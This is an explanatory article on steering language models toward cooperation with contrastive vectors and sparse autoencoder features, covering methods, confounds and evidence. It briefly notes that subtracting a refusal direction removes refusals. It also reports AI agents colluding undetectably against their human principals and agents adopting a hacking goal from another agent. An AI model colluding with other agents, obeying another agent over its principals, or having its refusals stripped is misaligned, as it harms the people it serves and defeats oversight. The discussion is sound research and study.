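# Steering language models toward cooperation with contrastive vectors and sparse autoencoder features, and whether the vectors compose

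## What steering changes inside a model, and what counts as cooperation

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) stay the same. Researchers have used the method to switch refusals on and off, and more recently to make models more cooperative in the small economic games that behavioural scientists use to study people.

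The vectors come from two main sources. A contrastive vector is the model's average internal state on examples of some behaviour minus its average on examples of the opposite. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal states from a large set of directions, any of which can serve as a steering vector. Two vectors, say one for cooperation and one for forgiveness, compose if adding both at once has the effect that their separate effects would predict. A failure to compose may reveal something about the units in which the model represents concepts, or only about how the researchers made the vectors.

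### The residual stream and the steering equation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and 8,192 in Llama 2 70B (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

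Each layer of a model reads the vector it receives, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel. At any depth it is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and it does no processing of its own. A steering vector added at layer 15 is still available to layer 20 unless a layer in between removes it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's output. The 1,000th number in an activation therefore need not mean anything by itself, and researchers look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

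Steering adds one more term to the running total:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer for one token, v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h, α is a number that sets the steering strength, and h′ is what the later layers receive. If h begins 2.0, −1.0 and v begins 0.5, 0.5, then a strength of 4 gives an h′ that begins 4.0, 1.0. A strength of zero leaves the activation unchanged, and a negative strength pushes it in the opposite direction. Only the product αv enters the equation, so doubling v and halving α changes nothing, and strengths from two papers are comparable only if their vectors have the same magnitude. Researchers also have to choose which tokens to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) distinguishes steering every token, including the prompt, from steering only the tokens that the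 model generates. Both methods keep the weights fixed, so steering takes far less compute than fine-tuning, as *VIAS* (2026) points out.

Refusal is the standard example. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in the residual stream of several open chat models that controls whether the model declines a request. Adding this direction produces refusals and subtracting it removes them. Few behaviours can be controlled this cleanly, and Levine calls current steering "often brittle and unreliable". One reason is that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation h it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum, a point that *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes about reusing one vector across contexts.

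Steering requires access to the activation h between two layers, which a commercial text-only interface does not provide. Only its developer can steer a closed model, so published experiments mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Concepts as directions

Why should adding a vector change a behaviour in a meaningful way at all, rather than just scrambling the output? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, with the distance along that direction standing for how strongly the concept applies. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a sum:

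activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each a is the direction for one concept, and each z is how strongly the text expresses that concept. The theoretical case for steering is that, if activations have this form, adding αa₁ raises z₁ by α and leaves every other concept unchanged.

Garg and colleagues separate this claim from a second one, that the model can read each z back out by comparing the activation with a matching "probe" vector. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" point partly the same way, but both concepts remain perfectly readable because each concept's probe is at a right angle to the other concept's direction. Whether two concepts interfere thus depends on the angle between one concept's direction and the other's probe. The angle between two steering vectors is only a hint about whether they will disturb each other.

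If the model represents more than a few thousand concepts, the sum has more terms than the activation has dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent these concepts with overlapping directions, which causes some interference but works as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Levine illustrates it with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. When two neighbouring concepts are both fully active, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1 because 0.31 leaks in from the second.

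In a space with thousands of dimensions, the leakage between any two directions can be far smaller. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that one of two random vectors of length 1 points along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or 0.016, which puts the two vectors within about one degree of a right angle. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this derivation for 384 dimensions, where the figure is 0.051. A simulation in *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) is consistent with it. At roughly the width of Llama-3.1-70B, 99.9% of random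 pairs should have a cosine between −0.036 and 0.036.

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but the number that are perpendicular to within a fixed small tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension. The limit comes from how many concepts are active at once. According to Garg and colleagues, for later layers to read concepts linearly, the number of dimensions a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts it stores, but roughly with the square of the number active at once.

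In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 between two steering vectors is nearly thirteen times the typical magnitude for random vectors. But random vectors may be too low a baseline. Luisto found that the vectors models assign to their tokens before the first layer tend to point in a shared direction, with an average cosine of 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT.

Cooperation may not have a direction of its own. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may also capture other features those examples share. Some concepts also need more than one direction. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found that Llama 2 7B represents the release dates of songs, films and books along a curve in several dimensions, and that steering along this curve could shift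 the year the model named. Only experiments can show whether cooperation has a single direction, as refusal does, or needs several, as release dates do.

### The games

The best-known test of cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time. The table gives the first player's points, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
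| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more in both cases, so game theorists call it dominant. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The order of the four payoffs creates the dilemma, so for a single round any numbers in the same order would do.

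Experimenters use several other games alongside it:

- In the Dictator game one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say.
- In the Ultimatum game the second player may reject the offer, and then neither gets anything.
- In the Trust game the first player sends part of a stake, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back.
- In a Public Goods game each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally.

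In a Public Goods game with N players, an endowment e for each player and a multiplier m between 1 and N, a player who contributes c earns (e − c) + m × (total contributions)/N. With seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if no one contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything ends with about 47, because each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

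Any of these games can run for many rounds, which lets players respond to earlier moves. A player using tit for tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The threat of retaliation no longer deters defection in the final round if all players know it is the last.

### How models play without steering

Unsteered models differ greatly in how much they cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven copies of a model at a time in 15 rounds of a Public Goods game with the numbers above. Each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the 2006 experiment the design builds on. GPT-4o gave 13.7, and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model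 that reasons at length before it answers, gave 5.4.

The paper concludes that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, which is hard to dispute for o1-mini but looks weaker as a general rule. All the reasoning models tested came from OpenAI, and o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. Choice of group also matters. Llama-3.3-70B joined the group with sanctions almost every time, while o1-mini joined it in 28% of cases. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

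Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large defect more often as a repeated game of known length nears its end. Their Prisoner's Dilemma result needs some caution because the paper's text labels Option A as defection, while its baseline payoff matrix makes Option A the cooperative move.

A more recent test of newer models had stranger results. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to fill a shared pool to 120 units. If the group fell short, everyone lost their savings with a probability that the experimenters varied from zero to one. Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero, although below a risk of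 one half the group would do better on average by contributing nothing. At zero risk, where a contribution reduces the player's savings and helps nobody, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing, but the other three and the fifth model tested, Grok 4.20, still contributed. Grok gave 37 of its 40 units.

### Cooperating and its lookalikes

In the games, a player cooperates when it chooses the move that makes the group better off even though another move would benefit the player more. Several different dispositions can lead a model to cooperate more often, so the number of cooperative moves is only weak evidence of why the model made them.

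Giving is the easiest to isolate, because a Dictator has nothing to gain from the other player. Trusting means accepting a risk in the hope of a return, as the first player does in the Trust game. Forgiving only appears in repeated play, when a player cooperates again after the other has defected. Expecting others to cooperate is a prediction, and it can make defecting more attractive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, but only 1 point more if the other defects. A vector that made a model more optimistic about its partner could therefore make it more exploitative.

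Obedience may be the most important confound, since language models receive their games as instructions. Huynh and colleagues tested this by adding an opening that told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions fell from 18 units under neutral wording to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20's barely changed. Much of the first two models' apparent generosity was a default that they dropped when the prompt named a goal. A steering vector might therefore raise contributions simply by making the model attend less to such a sentence.

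A model may cooperate because it misreads the payoffs, for example by taking the 5 for a penalty. It would score as perfectly cooperative but start defecting if somebody corrected it, so its moves are poor evidence of a cooperative disposition. Steering that damaged a model's arithmetic could produce the same score. Asking the model which option pays more can help detect a misreading, but correct answers don't show that the model uses the payoffs when it plays. When Huynh and colleagues asked such questions outside the game, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually ranked the options correctly and changed their ranking with the risk, yet their contributions hardly changed. Extreme caution might explain this at low risk, but it cannot explain contributing at zero risk. A better test is therefore to change the payoffs and see whether the model's choices change with them.

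In the other hard case, which involves no misunderstanding, two AI agents cooperate with each other against the people they work for. The dominance argument assumes that neither player can see how the other decides, so it doesn't apply to programs that can read each other's code. Levine describes a program, FairBot, that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots provably cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and no defector can exploit them. He warns that the same transparency would let agents collude against their human principals in ways that people could neither match nor detect. He also cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another agent rather than from a human. That was cooperation if only the agents count as players. Levine calls systems "cooperative"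 only if their dealings with people and other AIs turn out well for humanity, and the payoffs of a two-player game don't measure effects on anyone but the players.

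## Building a vector from contrasting examples

Contrastive vectors are the most common kind of steering vector, and making one requires no training. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) report making one for Llama 2 7B Chat in less than five minutes on a single GPU.

The procedure goes as follows:

1. Write pairs of texts that match as closely as possible, except that one shows the behaviour and its partner shows the opposite.
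2. Run the model on every text and record the activation at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over several.
3. Average the activations on each side of the contrast, and subtract the average for the opposite behaviour from the average for the behaviour itself.
4. Do this for several layers, test the resulting vectors at different strengths on fresh prompts, and keep the combination that changes the behaviour most without spoiling the text.

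For n pairs, the result is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here aᵢ⁺ is the activation on the text in pair i that shows the behaviour, aᵢ⁻ is the activation on its partner, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages over all the texts on each side. The two expressions are equal because the average of the differences is the difference of the averages, so shuffling the partners would leave the vector unchanged. Writing the texts in pairs still helps because both sides then cover the same topics.

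### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, which tracked cooperation, topic and politeness, and three pairs gave the differences (2, 1, 1), (2, −1, 1) and (2, 0, 1). Their average is (2, 0, 1). Topic cancels because it raised the second number in one pair and lowered it by the same amount in another. Politeness remains because the cooperative text was more polite in every pair, and adding more pairs written the same way wouldn't remove it. An unintended difference that accompanies the intended one is called a confound. Steering with this vector would push the model towards politeness as well as cooperation, and you couldn't tell from its output alone which of the two had changed its choices.

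Using more pairs reduces random noise in the vector, but it doesn't remove a confound. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity to the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises these figures slightly. Activation Addition, a 2023 predecessor of the method, used a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate", and Panickssery and colleagues criticise it for not working consistently across behaviours and prompts.

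### Two recipes

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions. In Braun's example, a question tests for impatience by offering 100 dollars after a week as option A and 10 dollars right now as option B. The researcher makes two copies of the question, adds the answer B to one and A to the other, and records the activation at that letter. Everything before the letter is identical, so length, topic and tone can't differ. The letters differ, but if the impatient answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, this difference cancels, as the topic did in the example above.

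Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions to check that they contained more than the answer letter. The points always separated by letter, but they began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, this second separation appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

The vectors for seven behaviours had uneven results. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model's goals) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The vector for coordinating with other AIs raised the probability of the matching answer from 0.22 to 0.39. But the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

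The persona-vector method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses text that the model writes itself. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies it to seven traits that matter in education. For each trait, the researchers write two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), one that encourages the trait and one that elicits its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer. The researchers keep only answers that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, run the model over them, and average the activations over all response tokens, separately for each prompt. The vector is the difference between the two averages.

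Some versions of the recipe change what the trait is contrasted with. *BILLY* (2025), which builds vectors for professional roles such as an environmentalist, uses a plain "helpful assistant" prompt for the negative side. A cooperation vector built against a selfish prompt points from selfishness to cooperation. If the negative prompt is neutral, the vector instead starts from the model's default, which may already be fairly cooperative. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which works with OLMo-3 7B and Apertus 8B, also tests its vectors on 20 separate neutral prompts that don't ask for the persona.

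The multiple-choice recipe controls the wording tightly, but it only records the model choosing a letter. The persona recipe records something closer to natural behaviour, but its two sets of responses can differ in anything the system prompts happen to change. The judge's filter removes responses that fail to show the trait but leaves these confounds in place, and it may even strengthen them if the judge recognises a trait by its stereotypical vocabulary.

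### Choosing the layer and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues added each vector at every layer in turn, with strengths of 1 and −1, to find the layer where it had the largest effect on 50 questions they hadn't used to build it. Layer 13 of 32 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B model. Larger strengths made free-form text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the researchers limited the range of strengths they used.

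They also reported their multiple-choice results on those same 50 questions, which inflates the results because the best of several dozen layers looks good partly by luck. The bias is probably small, since the different behaviours all peaked at similar layers. It is stricter to pick the settings on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoLexSteer* for vectors that shift a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They set aside 10% of their test sentences to find the settings that gave the strongest shift with the smallest rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They chose layer 11 and a strength of 1.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 8 and a strength of 1.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

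Measuring a vector's effect also requires a baseline, because a large enough push in any direction changes a model's output. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares its vectors with eight random ones of the same length. It counts an effect only if it is more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average effect, in the intended direction. It also scales steering strength by how much activations normally vary along each vector, so a strength of 1 is a comparable push for every vector.

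### What predicts whether a vector works

Even a vector built from a careful contrast can push many answers the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. They built each vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 new questions. For each question, they subtracted the model's raw score (logit) for the answer that didn't match the behaviour from its score for the one that did, with and without steering. Steering increased this difference on average but reduced it for about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

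Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the finished vector. In the three-number example the cosines are 0.91, 0.91 and 1, so the agreement is 0.94. The other is separation. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and computed

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

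where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two classes on the line and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. A high d′ means that the classes barely overlap. Behaviours with higher agreement and higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

The pairs agree far less in a real model than in the toy example. Braun compared the average length of a pair's difference with the length of the vector, and found a ratio of about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least. Because the vector is the average of the differences, the average component of the differences along the vector equals the vector's length. The ratios therefore correspond to typical cosines of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference points about 60° away from the vector.

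Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from vector length. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and leave a shorter vector, which changes the model's activations less at a strength of 1. Length has less effect on the share of questions that move the wrong way, since that depends mainly on the vector's direction.

Braun also tried two standard classifiers in place of the line through the averages, and they separated the classes almost completely even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weaker evidence of a clear direction than it seems, because a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. A classifier will therefore succeed on the examples it has learned from even if the behaviour has no clear direction. Drawing the line through the averages doesn't involve searching for a boundary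 that separates the classes, so overlap along that line is more informative.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends these findings to 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B. Across all the models, the correlation was still 0.74 when the researchers controlled for differences between datasets, and also 0.74 when they controlled for layers. Agreement predicted steerability nearly as well.

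To find out why, the researchers simulated activations with a known true direction and added noise from other directions. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the vector recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and had almost no relation to how much the directions overlapped. But the simulated noise was random, like the topic in the example above, so the simulation did not include a systematic difference like politeness.

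If the confound, politeness, contributes 3 instead of 1, the differences become (2, 1, 3), (2, −1, 3) and (2, 0, 3). Agreement rises from 0.94 to 0.98, but the cosine between the vector and pure cooperation falls from 0.89 to 0.55. High agreement shows that the pairs share some difference, but it doesn't show which difference they share.

Braun's comparison of seven ways to write the training prompts supports the same conclusion. When he added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the pair differences became so similar that ten pairs were nearly enough to determine the vector, but steering didn't improve. A likely reason is that every pair now shared the difference between the two instructions. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet behaviours that steered well with one type tended to steer well with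 the others. He takes this as a sign that some behaviours have no single direction that could be found with better prompts.

### Where to read the activations

The choice of token at which activations are recorded can matter as much as the choice of examples. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only what the model read and where they recorded its activations. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to mention a given thing (such as coffee), adopt a style, refuse requests or talk nonsense. An output counted as a success only if it showed the intended effect and remained readable. The table gives the average success rates.

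| Text the model reads | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Ye and colleagues got their best vectors from the point just before the model answers, when the text contains a request for the behaviour but no example of it. Answers that plainly showed the behaviour gave the worst vectors. They conclude that steering works through representations of what the model is about to do. When they removed the component along the direction found just before the answer from vectors built on full conversations, steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

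These are the best scores from a grid of layers and strengths, so they overstate what a fixed setting would achieve. The ranking seems more reliable, because using the last token of the prompt still scored higher than averaging over the answer when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

This counts against building vectors from finished answers alone, but the persona recipe differs because the system prompt stays in the model's context as it processes each response. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion for a small set of persona traits. Braun's results also fit poorly with those of Ye and colleagues. In his multiple-choice tests on Llama 2, taking the activation from before or after the answer made little difference to steering. Choosing between two letters may be too easy a test to reveal the gap that appears in free text.

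Making the contrasting prompts more alike also helped. Ye and colleagues took the activation for a prompt that leads up to the target behaviour and subtracted the activation for the same question and opening words of the answer, without the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour. For vectors built by averaging, success rose from 0.60 with an ordinary contrast to 0.86 in Gemma, from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama, and from 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen.

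### Confounds in a cooperation contrast

Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much of a vector's effect can come from confounds. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3 7B and Ministral 3 8B in two gambling tasks, in which a player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon before stopping. Vectors built from instructions such as "flip as many cards as possible" changed the models' play in 11 of 16 tests. The researchers then computed directions for surface features, such as the wording of the task and a preference for larger quantities, and removed each vector's components along those directions. The vectors kept only 32% of their effect on play, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 47%. This result may overstate the confounding, because preferring more cards is part of taking risks in the card game.

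Vectors built from descriptions of adventurous people, including one made with the persona recipe, did worse. These vectors, and others built from broader personality profiles, changed the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change their gambling in any of 40 tests. The vectors that changed gambling most contrasted the model's own cautious and risky choices, and they kept only 7% of their effect in the other gambling task. Similarly, a vector built from descriptions of kind, fair-minded people could make a model talk more cooperatively without changing how it plays.

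Cooperation is especially prone to confounds because cooperative people also tend to sound different from selfish ones. A model told to be cooperative is likely to write "we", "share" and "fair", thank its partner and explain itself at length, while a model told to be selfish may write "I" and "win" and be curt. The average over response tokens will include all of these differences. Multiple-choice items avoid most of them, but an option called "cooperate" still sounds nicer than one called "defect". In a Public Goods game, giving more also means writing a larger number, so a vector that merely favoured large numbers would raise contributions.

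Researchers can limit such confounds by matching the two sides of each pair or by filtering out flawed pairs. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. Wang and colleagues generate 500 candidate pairs for each pair of words and discard about three quarters of them, including pairs that differ too much in length or reveal the answer.

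*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the same response for both sides of the contrast. The model writes an answer under a neutral system prompt, then processes that answer under each of two opposed system prompts, and the researchers subtract one set of activations from the other. The response's vocabulary and tone can't enter the vector, because they are the same on both sides. The system prompts still differ in wording and length, however, and the paper points out that a difference in how the model processes a text doesn't show that it would act differently.

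A simpler way to remove politeness is to balance it across the pairs. If half of the pairs contrast a polite cooperator with a curt defector, and the other half contrast a curt cooperator with a polite defector, the third number in the example is 1 in half of the pairs and −1 in the rest, so it averages to zero. The preference for large numbers would cancel in the same way if half of the questions asked how many tokens to keep instead of how many to give.

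## Training a sparse autoencoder and choosing features to steer with

Researchers build a contrastive vector for a behaviour they have already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from a model's activations on ordinary, unlabelled text, and researchers then search these directions for one that changes the behaviour of interest. Others can search a published SAE for any concept. Much of the disagreement about steering with SAEs is about this search.

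### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature:

f = σ(Wh + b)

Each feature has its own row in the matrix W and its own constant, or bias, in b. Multiplying the row by h and adding the bias gives the feature a raw score. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero and lets the rest through. The result is the feature's activation level, which is never negative. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these levels:

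ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here m is the number of features, d₁ to dₘ are their decoder directions, and c is a fixed vector that the decoder always adds. The sum has the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis, but its directions come from training and are not guaranteed to match the model's concepts.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the decoder directions to make a loss as small as possible over a large sample of activations. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, give its standard form:

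L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in h and ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the activation levels, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than the activation has dimensions could rebuild every activation perfectly from many small contributions that mean nothing individually. The decoder directions also need a fixed length, normally 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making every f smaller and every d longer.

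This penalty also makes the SAE understate how active a feature is. Suppose an activation consists of an amount t of one feature, and the SAE estimates that amount as f. The loss is then (t − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = t − λ/2, so the estimate is too low by λ/2 whenever the feature is active. Two newer designs avoid this by limiting how many features are active, regardless of their levels.

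A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest raw scores for each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature, leaves scores at or above it unchanged, and sets lower scores to zero. Its penalty is λ times the number of active features (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*).

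Levine's pentagon of five overlapping directions shows what a threshold does. If one concept is active at level 1, comparing the activation with all five directions gives scores of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Setting the negative scores to zero leaves two false readings of 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 or TopK with k = 1 removes them and leaves the 1 unchanged.

### Public collections

Most steering studies use an SAE that somebody else trained. The most common source is Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, and Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses all three collections.

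*Qwen-Scope* (2026) added TopK autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3 8B, each dictionary has about 64,000 features, 16 times the 4,096 numbers in an activation. Only 50 or 100 features are active at once. Individual researchers also publish SAEs. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses one such SAE, with 65,536 features, for layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, alongside one from Gemma Scope.

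Even in 2026, most of the evidence on steering with SAE features comes from Gemma 2. Google trained most of Gemma Scope on the base models, while steering experiments usually use the instruction-tuned versions. Bayat and colleagues found that the SAEs transfer well from the base models to the instruction-tuned ones.

### Steering with one decoder direction

To steer with feature i, a researcher puts its decoder direction in place of v in the steering equation:

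h′ = h + αdᵢ

If dᵢ has length 1, the strength α is the distance that the activation moves.

Some researchers instead clamp the feature, which means holding its activation level at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen rebuild the activation with the changed level and then add back the original reconstruction error, h − ĥ, so that the SAE's inaccuracy doesn't disturb the model. Everything except the changed feature cancels, which leaves

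h′ = h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping therefore pushes hardest on tokens where the feature is inactive, and not at all where its level is already α.

Different features need different steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's explanation is that steering by α along one feature's direction also moves the activation by αc along any neighbour whose cosine similarity with it is c, and those neighbours may also promote refusal. If so, the features that need the least strength may also be the least specific.

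All 300 features that Khan and colleagues tested in Llama 3.1 8B eventually passed the ten-point mark. They had chosen these features in advance for their links to refusal, but their two controls only shuffle or drop the predictors and don't test random directions. Steering in any direction might therefore have raised refusals if it was strong enough.

### Four ways to choose a feature

Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows the passages on which each Gemma Scope feature is most active, with a short label written by a language model. You could search these labels for "cooperation", but a label can be a poor guide to what steering will do. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered Gemma 2 9B with three features whose labels all mention JSON, a data format. The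 three features produced correctly formatted output in 44%, 26% and 0% of cases. Two other features, whose labels seemed unrelated to lower case, made the model write entirely in lower case 91% and 92% of the time.

Jørgensen and Hansen replace the machine-written labels with human ones. They run Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and match features to the tags that their activity predicts best.

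Xie found the lower-case features by a second method, comparing activation levels on prompts with and without the instruction to write in lower case. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four statistics for ranking features this way: the difference in average activation level, the difference in how often the feature is active, a combination that requires both, and the mutual information between the feature's level and the model's behaviour (how much knowing one tells you about the other).

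All four rankings only roughly identified the features that steer well. In Gemma 2 2B, steering improved quickly as Liu and colleagues added features from the top of each ranking, then levelled off or got worse. They also made 32 sets, each with the top 50 features and 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and some of these steered better than the top 100. A few of 32 random sets could do better by chance, so the levelling off or decline is better evidence that highly ranked features are often useless or harmful.

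A third method is to look at the tokens that a feature promotes. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score for every possible next token, directly to the feature's decoder direction. For one feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the top tokens are all forms of "hair". This method needs only the weights and no text, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output, and is less reliable for early layers.

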